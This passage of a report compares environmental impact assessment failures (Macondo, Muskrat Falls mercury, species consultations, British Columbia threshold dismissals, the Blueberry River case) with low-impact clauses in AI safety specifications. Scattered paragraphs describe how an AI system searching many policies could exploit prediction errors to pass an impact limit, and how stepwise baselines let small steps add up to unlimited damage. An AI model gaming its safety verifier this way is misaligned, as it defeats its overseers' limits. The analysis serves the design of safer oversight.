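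The 1986 wording was broad enough to include a blowout like the one at Macondo. An earlier blowout had happened in the Gulf, so a study of another would hardly have been conjecture. Alexander considers it unclear whether the reviews broke the law, and no court had ruled on the exclusion when she wrote. The change in wording probably still mattered, because it altered the order in which agencies considered severity and likelihood. Under the 1978 rule, an agency that lacked information first described the worst outcome and then said how likely it was. Under the 1986 rule, it first decided whether a severe effect was reasonably foreseeable. Officials in the Gulf concluded from the US record that a catastrophic spill was not reasonably foreseeable, so they never assessed how severe one would be.

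The Macondo spill was large enough to dominate the average for deepwater drilling in the Gulf. Companies drilled 3,754 deepwater wells there between 1974 and 2010, and the oil from Macondo divided among all of them comes to about 1,100 barrels per well. For a single lease sale in the central Gulf, the agency had predicted total spills of 5,500 to 26,500 barrels from roughly 400 to 560 wells, or about 14 to 47 barrels per well. One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but this one was enough to make the agency's earlier average useless.

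A guaranteed-safe AI design could return to the older order of questions with less guesswork. Its verifier must cover every probability distribution in the world model, so the least favourable one serves as the worst case. How bad that case is depends on which distributions the designers include. If they included only distributions fitted to spills in US waters, the proof would have the same gap as the agency's reviews.

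### Mercury below Muskrat Falls

Muskrat Falls is a hydroelectric dam on the lower Churchill River in Labrador, in eastern Canada. Dams like it create a mercury problem even where no industry has polluted the water. When a reservoir covers soil, microbes break down the plant matter and use up the oxygen. Other bacteria that thrive without oxygen then convert mercury in the soil into methylmercury, which damages the nervous system. Methylmercury builds up in animals, so its concentration in fish and seals can be a million times that in the surrounding water.

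Below the dam, the river runs into Goose Bay and then into Lake Melville, a fjord 180 kilometres long where Labrador Inuit have treaty rights to hunt and fish. The developer, Nalcor Energy (2015), told residents that modelling showed mercury concentrations would fall rapidly as the water was diluted in Goose Bay, reaching background levels "within Lake Melville". Its 2009 environmental assessment had predicted no effect on the lake for the same reason. The assessment's boundary therefore depended on a claim about how the water would mix, unlike the fixed distance cut-offs that regulators build into some air-pollution models.

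The panel that the federal and provincial governments had appointed to review the project did not simply accept this. In response to one of the panel's information requests, the developer commissioned Oceans Limited's *Modeling the Dispersion of Mercury and Phosphorous in Lake Melville* (2010), a three-dimensional simulation of the lake and the bay. The Joint Review Panel (2011) then concluded that the project would have significant adverse effects on land and resource use if Lake Melville came to need consumption advisories (official warnings to eat less of certain foods). The panel would have had no reason to include that condition if it had felt sure that the mercury would stop short of the lake. The two governments responded in March 2012, and NationTalk's *Governments of Canada and Newfoundland and Labrador Respond* (2012) quotes the federal minister welcoming the decision as "an important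 step" for an ambitious renewable energy project.

### Two independent forecasts for Lake Melville

Researchers based mainly at Harvard then sampled Lake Melville's water, sediment and plankton in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Freshwater discharges drive high levels of methylmercury in Arctic marine biota* (Schartup, Balcom and colleagues, 2015). They found that a layer of fresh water from the rivers floats on salt water from the sea all year. The Churchill supplies more than 60 percent of the fresh water, so whatever it carries stays mostly near the surface, where the plankton live.

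The lake is 83.5 metres deep on average. If river water spreads through only the top 10 metres, a dissolved substance ends up about eight times as concentrated as it would if it mixed through the full depth. Schartup and colleagues used experiments with flooded soil to estimate that the reservoir would increase methylmercury inputs to the lake by 25 to 200 percent. They also found that the lake's surface water already produced more methylmercury than the rivers delivered.

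Calder, Schartup and colleagues (2016), in *Future Impacts of Hydroelectric Power Development on Methylmercury Exposures*, followed the effect from the soil to people's diets. They estimated methylmercury production from the carbon content of the soil, using a relationship found at other flooded sites. A model of the lake converted the river's load into concentrations in surface water. They then combined these with measurements from local fish, birds and seals, a dietary survey of 1,145 Inuit and hair samples from 571. The forecasts for water, in picograms (trillionths of a gram) per litre, were:

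| Place | Before flooding | Expected peak | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill River | 17.5 | 180 | 90–300 |
| Lake Melville, surface | 17 | 44 | 28–69 |

Average exposure among the Inuit would double. In Rigolet, the northernmost of the three communities studied, the median would nearly triple, and more than half of the young children and women of childbearing age would exceed the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose. People in Rigolet eat more local fish and game than people nearer the dam, so distance from the dam was a poor guide to who would be exposed.

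These forecasts might be too high, because Calder and colleagues assumed that methylmercury in animals reaches a steady balance with the peak concentration in the water. In earlier reservoirs, methylmercury production peaked within one to three years, but animals took up to ten years to reach their maximum, so concentrations in the water may fall before the animals catch up. The forecasts could also be too low, because the calculation left out fish that start eating other fish killed by turbines. This happened below a reservoir in Québec and raised the mercury levels of the fish that ate them. Both sides had an interest in the result. The Nunatsiavut Government, which represents Labrador Inuit, helped to fund the study, and Nalcor paid for the modelling that supported its own position.

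Before the public utility Hydro-Québec built two small run-of-river dams in Québec, its models predicted no noticeable change in fish mercury. *Cumulative Effects of Watershed Disturbances and Run-of-river Dams on Mercury Cycling* reports that monitoring five years after construction found a significant increase, especially in large predatory fish, and that the nearby Indigenous community received new advice on eating them. The utility had used models developed for large reservoirs, in which the flooded area largely determined the result. This failed prediction supports scepticism about the developer's forecast at Muskrat Falls, but Calder and colleagues also applied a relationship from other sites to a new one.

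### Follow-up on both sides of the boundary

By 2018 the developer, Nalcor, no longer treated Lake Melville as too far downstream to be affected. Reed Harris Environmental's *Updated analysis of predicted increases in methylmercury concentrations* (2018), which Nalcor commissioned, extended the predictions to Goose Bay and Lake Melville. Baker's *Summary of Post-Exposure Human Health Risk Assessment from Methylmercury in Seafood* (2018) used the new modelling to estimate the health risk to people who eat food from both. An independent expert committee had been working on ways to reduce the risk since August 2017. One proposal was to cap wetlands before flooding, and Indigenous Watchdog reports the Nunatsiavut Government's complaint that money intended for this went elsewhere.

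The reservoir reached its full extent in about September 2019, going by the dates in *Muskrat Falls Reservoir Methylmercury Monitoring* (Gosse, 2021). Water sampling had begun three years earlier, which provides a baseline. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador publishes the results for the reservoir, the river, Goose Bay and Lake Melville on a data page, *Methylmercury Monitoring in the Muskrat Falls Reservoir*, last updated on January 26, 2026. The laboratory can detect 10 picograms per litre, so it can detect a rise in the lake from 17 to 44, or even to 28.

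Other teams measure mercury in the animals. WSP Canada's *2024 Muskrat Falls Environmental Effects Monitoring* (2025) sets out yearly mercury sampling until concentrations have peaked and declined. Dillon Consulting (2025) estimated the 2024 health risk from concentrations measured that year in key fish and seal species, whereas its reports for 2021 to 2023 had included estimates based on predicted peak concentrations.

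If the reservoir behaved like earlier ones, methylmercury production peaked by about 2022, so concentrations in the lake's surface water that stayed near baseline through those years would be strong evidence against Calder and colleagues' forecast. Concentrations in fish and seals could keep rising until about 2029, so low levels in 2024 would be weaker evidence.

The assessment left out a catastrophic spill in the Gulf, and one happened. For Lake Melville, the Harvard studies establish a credible risk but not that methylmercury in the lake actually rose, so they are not enough to make the case a confirmed omission. Even if Nalcor's first prediction was right, the case shows that the company drew its boundary using an assumption about mixing that outsiders found a serious reason to doubt. Nalcor's own consultants were modelling the area beyond that boundary a year before the reservoir was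 full.

An outsider could have known part of this in 2009. Studies of older Canadian reservoirs had reported two- to ninefold increases in fish mercury, and by 1994 researchers had also described raised mercury in fish below a Québec dam. The numbers for Lake Melville came only after the governments had approved the project, though well before the final flooding.

### Leaving out the improbable and the distant

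Both exclusions depended on a cut-off that concealed a factual claim, which somebody could have examined separately. The low probabilities for the Gulf came partly from leaving out Ixtoc, which was across a maritime border. The cut-off at Muskrat Falls was in effect a prediction that mercury concentrations beyond it would be negligible.

A geographic boundary is much easier to check than a low probability. Researchers can sample beyond the boundary before and after the project, and at Muskrat Falls a few seasons of fieldwork were enough to challenge the dilution argument. With a low probability, observers have almost nothing to measure. Each successful well before Macondo looked like further evidence of safety, but even hundreds of them were compatible with a serious risk. AI specifications may therefore need different remedies for the two kinds of omission. If designers leave out distant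 variables, they can require measurements of some of them. If they leave out rare events, monitoring will probably be too late, so they need a bound on how bad the event could be or a reason why the system cannot cause it.

Measurement helps less when an action is hard to undo. Mercury in older reservoirs took decades to return to its earlier level. If sampling revealed a problem in Lake Melville, officials could warn people about the fish, but the flooded soil would keep releasing methylmercury for years.

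## How often predictions held and tests stopped a project

Macondo and Muskrat Falls attracted attention because their assessments had left something out, so they are a poor guide to how often assessments go wrong. Researchers study that through *audits*, which compare the predictions for finished projects with what happened. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, knows of only a handful of such studies, with mixed results. There are far more data on how often a legal test stopped a project, but they are harder to interpret.

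### Audits of predicted effects

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions from the environmental statements of 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. Using site visits, interviews and document searches, the researchers tested 488 of the predictions and rated 383 as accurate or nearly accurate and 105 as inaccurate. The other 377 could not be tested, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague, or the answer depended on timing.

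The success rate depends heavily on what one does with those 377:

| Treatment of the untestable predictions | Accurate or nearly accurate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 383 of 488, or 78.5% |
| Count them as failures | 383 of 865, or 44% |
| Count them as accurate | 760 of 865, or 88% |

If the auditors scored the testable predictions correctly, the true share of accurate predictions could be anywhere from 44 to 88 percent. The lower figure is the share of all predictions that were testable and proved correct. It is not an estimate of how often assessors were right, since many of the untested predictions may also have come true. But it is arguably the better figure for judging a low-impact clause, because nobody can enforce a limit on an effect that is too vague to measure or that nobody measures.

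The main American audit, published in 1987, covered 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 US impact statements, and relatively few were inaccurate. But only 30 percent of the impacts were clearly close to their forecasts, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was so vague. A prediction of "some warming" in a river fits both 0.01 degrees and 5 degrees. A strict scorer would therefore give these statements 30 percent, and a lenient one nearly 60 percent or more. Karkkainen argues in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that predictions are always inexact and open to challenge, so agencies protect themselves from lawsuits with long documents that contain little information.

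The Australian result is lower. R. C. Buckley published a review of 181 impact statements in 1991 and found predictions less than 50 percent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments*. This could mean that fewer than half of the predictions were right, or that a typical prediction missed the actual value by more than a factor of two. It probably means the latter, in which case we can't compare it directly with the British rate. If a statement predicted 1 degree of warming and the actual warming was 2 degrees, the prediction would score 50 percent on Buckley's scale but would presumably count as inaccurate on the British one. We can therefore infer very little from the differences between the three audits about which country has the better assessors.

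A formal world model would solve the problem of vague predictions such as "some warming", because it has to give probabilities, which can be tested against measurements. It would not help where measurements are missing.

More recent checks are narrower. In 2009 researchers forecast that Spain's Egyptian vultures would die out, with deaths at wind farms as a major concern. *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?*, from December 2025, compared the forecast with monitoring data and found that the extinction had not happened and that some populations were stable or growing slightly. Fewer birds had died from poison or at wind farms than the forecast assumed, and the survivors had raised more young. The vultures' survival doesn't prove that the turbines were harmless, since nobody could observe the same birds without turbines. Auditing a project's effect also requires a baseline for what would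 have happened without the project, and that baseline is always partly a guess.

Predictions of benefits can fail as well. Three coal mines in British Columbia delivered 59 percent of the jobs and 34 percent of the corporate tax revenue that their developers had forecast. Officials weigh such benefits against environmental harm, so an inflated forecast can lead them to approve a project even if its environmental predictions are accurate. Other recent work, such as the Centre for Smart Future's *Assessing the Assessments* (2026) on Sri Lanka, examines the quality of assessment reports, which is much easier to study than what happened afterwards.

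### Effects that nobody predicted

An audit checks only listed predictions, so the success rate excludes any effect the assessors left out. The statement for the cooling plant could score 100 percent by being right about the machine's temperature, the noise, the traffic and the number of jobs, even if the plant killed every fish in the river. This is the main flaw in the accuracy figures for the purposes of this report.

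Some auditors looked for impacts that the assessments had not predicted. Wood and colleagues found only six across their 28 projects. In the American audit, unanticipated impacts were even rarer than inaccurate forecasts. EIANZ also considers it rare for assessors to miss an impact entirely. This is evidence against the view that assessments of ordinary projects routinely miss major effects.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because auditors only find a surprise if it left some trace. If N is the true number of unpredicted impacts and p is the chance of finding each one, the expected count is

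**count = N × p**

With a count of six, N would be about 12 if p were one half and about 120 if p were one in twenty, but nobody knows p. Site visits and interviews would probably reveal a flooded footpath, but they would not reveal methylmercury in a fjord unless somebody had already sampled the water. *Biodiversity Monitoring in Impact Assessment Follow-up* (2025), a study of a mine in the Brazilian Amazon, notes that regulators may not have the resources to follow up at all.

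A sample of 28 projects, like the 901 deepwater wells without a major blowout, is too small to rule out rare disasters. If one project in 1,000 causes a catastrophe that nobody predicted, the chance that the sample contains none is about 97 percent. A success rate also does not measure severity. Counting the six surprises as failures alongside the 488 tested predictions would lower the British rate from 78.5 to 77.5 percent, even if one of the six had done more damage than all the predicted effects combined.

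Omissions may also explain some of the errors that auditors did find. Graham Wood (1999), in *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques*, measured the gap between predicted and actual impacts in three cases and considered how scoping decisions could have contributed to it. For example, assessors who ignore a second factory discharging warm water upstream will get the river's temperature wrong, even though temperature is on their list of impacts. An auditor who finds such an error at least has a reason to look for the omission.

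### Predicted and actual costs of regulations

Economists have run similar checks on the predicted cost of new regulations. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared government estimates for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules with later studies of those rules. It counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure was within the estimate's stated error range or within 25 percent of the estimate.

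| What the agency estimated | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Agencies overestimated total costs six times as often as they underestimated them. One reason is that people adapt. US officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers found ways round the problem and had to destroy only three cows. Some rules also cost less than expected because companies didn't fully comply, so those rules achieved less than planned.

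Goodstein and Hodges reported a more extreme result in The American Prospect. For all but one of the dozen rules they examined, the first estimate was at least double the actual cost. Harrington and colleagues object that some of these estimates came from the regulated industries, which have a motive to exaggerate, and that some of the "actual" costs were only later forecasts. As with the environmental audits, the measured accuracy depends heavily on which figures are compared.

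The direction of the error may depend on who complains. Harrington and colleagues point out that regulated companies often protest in public when an agency underestimates their costs. Damage to a river draws protest only if people take up its cause, so there may be less pressure to correct a prediction that understates environmental damage. An AI developer would face the same imbalance, because customers would complain at once if a clause blocked useful work, but perhaps no one would ever report a harm outside the model.

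According to Harrington and colleagues, agencies' cost estimates also normally omit disrupted production, managers' time, discouraged investment and slower innovation, mainly because there are no credible data. The researchers' own comparison omits such costs for much the same reason. Some models of the whole economy suggest that the long-run social cost of regulation is 30 to 50 percent above direct spending. If so, an agency could predict direct costs of $100 million, see companies spend exactly that, and have its estimate judged perfectly accurate, even though the rule cost society $130–150 million.

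Doubt about whether an effect exists can have the same result. The US Environmental Protection Agency left waste such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its cost estimates for three of five waste rules because it was unsure whether the rules would cover such waste, according to an earlier study by Fraas and Lutter that Harrington and colleagues describe. The rules did cover it, and a later exemption saved an estimated $200 million.

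Public projects can run over budget even when the cost estimates are honest and right on average. Harrington and colleagues describe this as a "winner's curse", in which planners choose components by estimated cost and so tend to pick the ones whose costs were underestimated.

Impact limits have the same weakness. Suppose a developer has ten designs for the cooling plant, each of which would really warm the river by 0.6 degrees, and the limit is 0.5. Each prediction is wrong by 0.2 degrees, independently and with equal chances of being too high or too low. The chance that at least one design passes is

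**1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.999**

and whichever design passes will break the limit. An AI system that searched thousands of policies for one with a predicted impact below ε would exploit such errors much more thoroughly than a human developer could. A verifier that took the worst case within 0.2 degrees of each prediction would reject all ten designs. To set that margin, the designers would have to know how wrong their predictions can be, and audits are the obvious way to learn that.

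### Few significant effects and few rejections

A prediction can influence a decision only if someone treats it as important. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including California, Brazil, Queensland, and England and Wales. It counted the effects that each statement called significant and looked at how that judgment was reached, but did not check predictions against outcomes. The median statement reported two significant effects and no significant cumulative effects.

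Singh and colleagues offer two explanations. The process may filter out harmful projects before anyone writes the final statement, or the methods may be biased against finding significant effects. They could not rule out the first, but their evidence for the second is fairly strong.

Mitigation is the clearest example. About a fifth of the statements gave the significance of effects both before and after mitigation. These listed 447 significant effects for which the developer had proposed a remedy, and predicted that 425 of them (95 percent) would no longer be significant after the remedy, although most of the remedies did not exist yet. Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well its remedies would work and how uncertain this was. Some remedies came with phrases such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the developer would carry them out at all.

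The statements also tended to cover too short a period. Nine of them dealt with mines at risk of acid drainage, in which exposed rock makes the water acidic. This can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes, but eight of the nine covered only the short term, mostly no more than four years after closure. Only 4 percent of the 68 statements assessed whether effects might amplify or offset one another, and only three documented a model of causes and effects used in deciding what to assess. None proposed extra measures against cumulative effects, perhaps because a developer usually controls only its own site.

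All 68 assessments relied on professional judgment for most or all of their findings on significance. About half used numerical thresholds for some effects, but ten assessments from British Columbia suggest that a threshold may not be enough to determine whether an effect is significant.

When Singh and colleagues collected their data, governments had approved 78 percent of the projects, rejected 4 percent and not yet decided on the rest. They had therefore approved about 95 percent of the projects they had decided on. Assessment may also have led developers to redesign or drop projects before a decision, so the rejection rate is a poor measure of what assessment achieves.

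### A species test that can forbid a project

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is closer to a hard limit than the National Environmental Policy Act because it can forbid a project as well as require a study. Under section 7, federal agencies must not fund, permit or carry out anything likely to "jeopardize" a listed species or harm habitat officially designated as critical to it. An agency whose project may affect such a species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most sea life, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The service writes a formal opinion unless it agrees that harm is unlikely. If it finds jeopardy, it must suggest alternatives that would avoid the harm, if any exist.

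Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, analysed every consultation that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from 2008 to April 2015. Both worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. Li (2017), in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*, set the results before Congress alongside those of an earlier study:

| Period | Consultations | Formal | Jeopardy findings | Projects stopped |
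|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 73,560 | 2,000 | 350 | 18 |
| 2008–April 2015 | 88,290 | 6,829 | 2 | 0 |

Li's testimony puts the recent rate of jeopardy findings at 0.0023 percent of all consultations. The rate is about 0.03 percent, or one in 3,400, among formal consultations, where the question of jeopardy arises. The formal-consultation rate for 1987–1991 was 17.5 percent, but two consultations produced 63 percent of those findings, so the fall should be interpreted with caution.

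Owen (2013), in *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms*, collected more than 4,000 formal opinions and found jeopardy in 0.54 percent of those from the marine service and 7.2 percent of those from the Fish and Wildlife Service. Excluding opinions from Utah lowers the Fish and Wildlife Service rate to 2.4 percent. Jeopardy was uncommon in every recent sample, but the rate depends a lot on which opinions one counts.

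The usual reply, for which there is good evidence, is that the services change projects before they reach a formal finding. Biologists told Owen that they routinely ask agencies to revise their plans, and he concluded that the services obtain changes to nearly every project on which they consult. Of the 138 opinions he read closely, 96 percent imposed further measures to limit harm. The law firm Nossaman, writing from the developers' side in *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7*, adds that a project can bear heavy costs without ever receiving a jeopardy finding. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how much the law requires.

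Li partly accepts the reply but doubts that it explains everything. Some of the projects were highly controversial, and their sponsors cared mainly about getting them built. Li suspects that tight budgets and political pressure led the service to approve some that needed further changes. Either fear of the test or leniency in applying it would produce a table with almost no jeopardy findings, so the table doesn't show which mattered more. Separating the two would require the original plans and measurements of what happened to the species. An AI developer could keep the equivalent records with little effort by storing every policy that the verifier rejected and the changes that got a later version approved.

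The consultations also support having someone independent apply the test. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (2019) covers 17 years of consultations with the marine service. In more than a fifth of them, the agency proposing the action disagreed with the service's experts about its effects, and the agency's judgment could have given species too little or too much protection. If those agencies had screened their own projects, many of these errors would probably have gone uncorrected.

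Even a finding of jeopardy may not hold. In May 2025 the marine service concluded that oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico could threaten the survival of Rice's whale unless companies took precautions. The latest estimate was that 51 of these whales remained, and experts believe the Deepwater Horizon spill killed some of the others. A court had thrown out the service's previous opinion after environmental groups argued, among other things, that it did not properly consider future oil spills.

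The new opinion let drilling continue, with measures to stop ships from hitting the whales. On March 31, 2026, a committee of senior officials exempted the activity from section 7 altogether, because the Secretary of Defense had declared the exemption necessary for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes it as the first exemption on those grounds. Several groups have sued. How well a limit in an AI specification holds would likewise depend on the rules about who may suspend it.

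Projects more commonly get around the test because their harms are treated as small. Owen found that the services do not apply Section 7 to minor damage to critical habitat, although it appears to forbid any damage. In the 138 opinions he read closely, they described every harmful change as minor, not always convincingly. They also issued guidance telling biologists to ignore other future federal projects because those would have their own consultations. This reasoning is much like that in *Kleppe* and has the same weakness. A separate comparison of more than 120 consultations found that both services often failed to account for harm they had already authorised.

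## Significance judgments and accumulated damage in British Columbia

Anyone can compare a prediction with a numerical threshold, but evidence from British Columbia suggests that this makes harm harder to dismiss only if the people making the comparison have to accept the result. Researchers there examined what assessors wrote when their own predictions exceeded a threshold. In the north-east of the province, an Indigenous nation later persuaded a court that decades of separately approved oil, gas and forestry projects had together broken a treaty.

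### Ten assessments and four ways past a threshold

In *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2018), Clarke Murray, Wong and colleagues reviewed ten recent assessments from British Columbia. Each assessment covered *valued components* that the assessors had chosen to study, such as a fish population or local air quality. The researchers recorded how the assessors judged significance, whether they used a numerical threshold, whether the predicted effect exceeded it, and what they concluded.

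Assessors used thresholds for fewer than 10 percent of the valued components and mostly relied on reasoned argument for the rest. According to UBC's interview with two of the researchers, *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, the ten projects included the Northern Gateway pipeline, and the thresholds covered matters such as air quality, water quality and human health. The assessors predicted that some effects would exceed the thresholds, and in every such case they found a reason to call the effect not significant.

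Horvath, an assessment practitioner, noted in a conference presentation that British Columbia's official guidance from 2013 included the principle of defining a point beyond which an adverse effect is significant. Horvath was still surprised at how many practitioners failed to explain how they had reached their judgments.

Clarke Murray and colleagues found four kinds of reasons for dismissing an exceedance, sometimes used in combination. To illustrate these, suppose the threshold for the cooling plant's river is half a degree of warming and the assessors predict 0.8 degrees over a ten-kilometre stretch.

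An assessor can make an impact seem less significant by measuring it over a larger area. Averaged over 100 kilometres of river, the same warming is only 0.08 degrees. Gerald Singh, one of the researchers, gave The Narwhal the example of losing a fish stock that a community depends on, which seems less important if the assessor considers the whole species across the province. A wider scale is sometimes correct, for instance if the fish move freely along the river, but not if they all spawn in the warm stretch. Readers often can't tell which applies. In many of the statements that Singh and colleagues sampled internationally, assessors discussed a species without specifying the population.

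Assessors also appealed to uncertainty in their models, arguing that the predicted problem might not occur. Suppose the prediction for the river could be wrong by up to 0.4 degrees in either direction, with every value equally likely. The real warming then lies between 0.4 and 1.2 degrees, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold is

**(1.2 − 0.5) / (1.2 − 0.4) ≈ 0.88**

so the uncertainty is a poor reason to dismiss it.

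Some assessors substituted a less strict threshold, such as one from another jurisdiction. This may be reasonable if the original threshold did not suit local conditions. But an assessor who chooses a threshold after seeing the prediction can probably find one that the project meets.

The remaining argument was that conditions had already passed the threshold before the project began. The assessor reasons that if the river is already too warm, one more plant makes little difference. Singh called this "scorched earth reasoning" because conditions can still get worse. It is the most harmful of the four arguments, since it removes protection from the places that are already the most damaged.

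These arguments closely match choices in a low-impact clause. Changing the scale alters the distance measure d, and a laxer threshold raises ε. The other two concern the baseline and the range of predictions that the verifier must consider. Designers of an AI specification can fix all four before they run the verifier. But they could still loosen the specification after it rejects a useful policy, which would repeat the assessors' mistake at an earlier stage, so someone other than the developer should have to approve such changes.

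### Hegmann's critique and the reply

Hegmann (2019) published a critique in the same journal under the same title, objecting that the researchers had defamed practitioners, wanted to turn assessment into a scientific enterprise, overlooked its complexity, and ignored regulators' independent review. The researchers published a reply to all four points.

They answered the charge of defamation by saying that the conflict of interest lies in the institution, not in corrupt individuals. Developers usually hire the consultants who assess their projects. Hegmann has a point about tone, since phrases like "scorched earth reasoning" sound like accusations. The study also measured what assessors wrote, which cannot show why they wrote it.

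A biologist using a pseudonym told National Observer about assessing a large gas project on the province's north coast that would destroy critical fish habitat. The biologist called the risk "significant". A manager said this endangered the project, and the biologist later lost the job. One anonymous account cannot show how common such pressure on significance judgments is, but a review of published reports would miss it.

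Hegmann's objection to treating assessment as a science is partly right, because measurements can't establish how much a fish population matters to people. But whether a predicted concentration exceeds a government limit is a factual question, and the researchers replied that they were criticising the science used as evidence. An official may have good reasons to accept the harm, but the honest way to do so is to call the effect significant and defend the approval. Jackie Lerner, another of the researchers, said in the UBC interview that a project generally does not go ahead after a finding of significant effects, so consultants have a strong incentive to avoid the word "significant".

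The appeal to complexity is weaker. Complexity could explain why assessors excused some exceedances but, the researchers replied, not why they excused all of them. This reply is stronger the more exceedances there were. If fair judgment would excuse half of them, assessors would excuse five out of five about 3 percent of the time and ten out of ten about 0.1 percent of the time. Exceedances in the same report are not independent, so the true odds would be less extreme. Still, real uncertainty should sometimes make assessors more cautious, and in these cases it never did.

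The researchers compared the developers' reports with the final government decisions and found the same judgment of significance in 93 to 95 percent of cases. They concluded that regulators depend heavily on the developers' information. The rate of agreement does not prove this, because findings of significance were so rare. If a report calls 97 of 100 effects not significant, a regulator who judged all 100 not significant without reading the report would agree with it 97 percent of the time, and a careful regulator who found the report sound might agree just as often. But government review seldom changed the result, which undermines Hegmann's use of that review as a safeguard.

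In *Murray River Coal Project*, the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency found that a proposed mine in British Columbia was likely to have significant cumulative effects on Aboriginal peoples' use of caribou. It reasoned that, even after mitigation, the mine and other past and future activities would together undermine the survival and recovery of a caribou herd.

The study's main finding holds up, since none of Hegmann's objections explains the uniform result. However, the study covers only ten assessments from one province, so it does not establish how often assessors elsewhere explain away a threshold.

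Experts disagree about the remedy. Kai Chan, also one of the researchers, wants developers to pay the consultants but regulators to choose them. Justina Ray of the Wildlife Conservation Society Canada told National Observer that governments often hire the same consultants and that industry can capture agencies too. She would prefer a demanding review of the consultants' reports. Money also limits who can challenge a report. Lerner told The Narwhal that companies often spend about $3 million on an assessment, compared with about $150,000 for affected communities.

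### How a moving baseline hides the total

A moving baseline, like the one in *Kleppe*, gets projects past a threshold without any of these arguments. Suppose a caribou herd starts with 1,000 square kilometres of undisturbed forest. Each project disturbs 2 percent of whatever undisturbed forest is left, and assessors count a loss as significant only if it exceeds 5 percent of the forest that exists when they write. After n projects, the share of the original forest that has gone is

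**1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ**

| Project | Undisturbed forest before it | Loss from this project | Original forest lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 km² | 20 km² | 2% |
| 22nd | 654 km² | 13 km² | 36% |
| 50th | 372 km² | 7 km² | 64% |
| 94th | 153 km² | 3 km² | 85% |

Every project passes, and later projects look more modest than earlier ones because there is less forest left to disturb. If assessors instead compared the total loss with the original 1,000 square kilometres and set a limit of 35 percent, the 22nd project would fail.

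An assessor who does know about the 35 percent limit can still approve the 23rd project by arguing that others have already exceeded it. Earlier damage therefore helps the next developer both before the total reaches the limit, when the damage is hidden in the baseline, and afterwards, when assessors can use it to justify approval.

Singh and colleagues found that only 15 percent of the statements in their international sample explicitly treated cumulative effects as a sum. When the statements gave a method, it was usually to look for overlap between the areas disturbed by different projects. In the caribou example, 94 projects on separate patches of forest would have no overlap.

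Under the stepwise baseline, an AI system can likewise do unlimited damage in small enough steps if its clause limits only the effect of each step. A baseline of inaction from the start would count all the damage the system itself had done to the original forest, but not the damage done by others. If 94 AI systems each cleared one patch, each would be compared with a world in which the other 93 had still cleared theirs.

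### The Blueberry River treaty claim

The Blueberry River First Nations live in north-eastern British Columbia. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, a year after the Crown and other Indigenous leaders first signed it. The treaty protects their rights to hunt, trap and fish, except on land that the government has "taken up" for settlement, mining, lumbering, trading or other purposes. The Crown had also promised that they would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never joined it.

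The treaty sets no limit on how much land can be taken up under the exception, and each new well or logging site takes up a little more. Blueberry argued that so much land had been taken up that its members could no longer meaningfully exercise their rights. Earlier treaty cases had concerned a single permit or law, so a claim about the combined effect of many lawful permits was new.

On June 29, 2021, after hearings that had begun in May 2019, Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia accepted the claim in *Yahey v. British Columbia*. She held that the province's power to take up land "is not infinite" and that the province breaks the treaty if it takes so much that Blueberry can no longer meaningfully hunt, trap and fish as part of its way of life. She found that the territory no longer had enough suitable land for this and that the province had not justified the infringement.

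### Measuring the disturbance

The claim area covers about 40,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Switzerland. Blueberry had given the province an atlas of industrial disturbance there, based almost entirely on the province's own data up to January 2016. A second dataset came from a joint planning process between the province and seven Treaty 8 First Nations.

| Source | Within 250 m of a disturbance | Within 500 m |
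|---|---|---|
| Blueberry's atlas, January 2016 | 73% | 84% |
| Joint dataset, September 2018 | 85% | 91% |

The industrial sites themselves covered 13 percent of the area in the atlas. The other figures are much higher because they include a strip of land, or *buffer*, around every site. A road ten metres wide with a 250-metre buffer on each side becomes a strip 510 metres wide, 51 times the width of the road. Buffers of neighbouring sites overlap, so the total area covered grows by a much smaller factor.

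The joint dataset counted communities, trails and recreational sites, which the atlas left out, so the rise from 73 to 85 percent does not measure how much was built in two years. Justice Burke thought new development might explain part of the difference, but either figure was high enough to support her conclusions.

The province objected that the data overstated the damage. Some of the records showed what companies had permission to build rather than what they had built. The province also argued that not every disturbance harms wildlife and that people can still hunt in a logged area. These are fair criticisms of the percentages as a measure of harm. A cartographer who checked the atlas for Blueberry found it sound but could not say whether 250 or 500 metres was the right buffer. But the judge also had evidence about wildlife and testimony from Blueberry members about their attempts to hunt,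 trap and fish.

The caribou figures are harder to dismiss because they can be compared with a threshold. In 2012 Canada's environment department set a limit of 35 percent disturbance for a herd's range, which would give the herd a 60 percent chance of sustaining itself. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggest that the part of the claim area used by the Chinchaga herd was already 79 to 93 percent disturbed, counting land within 250 metres of a disturbance, which is more than twice that limit.

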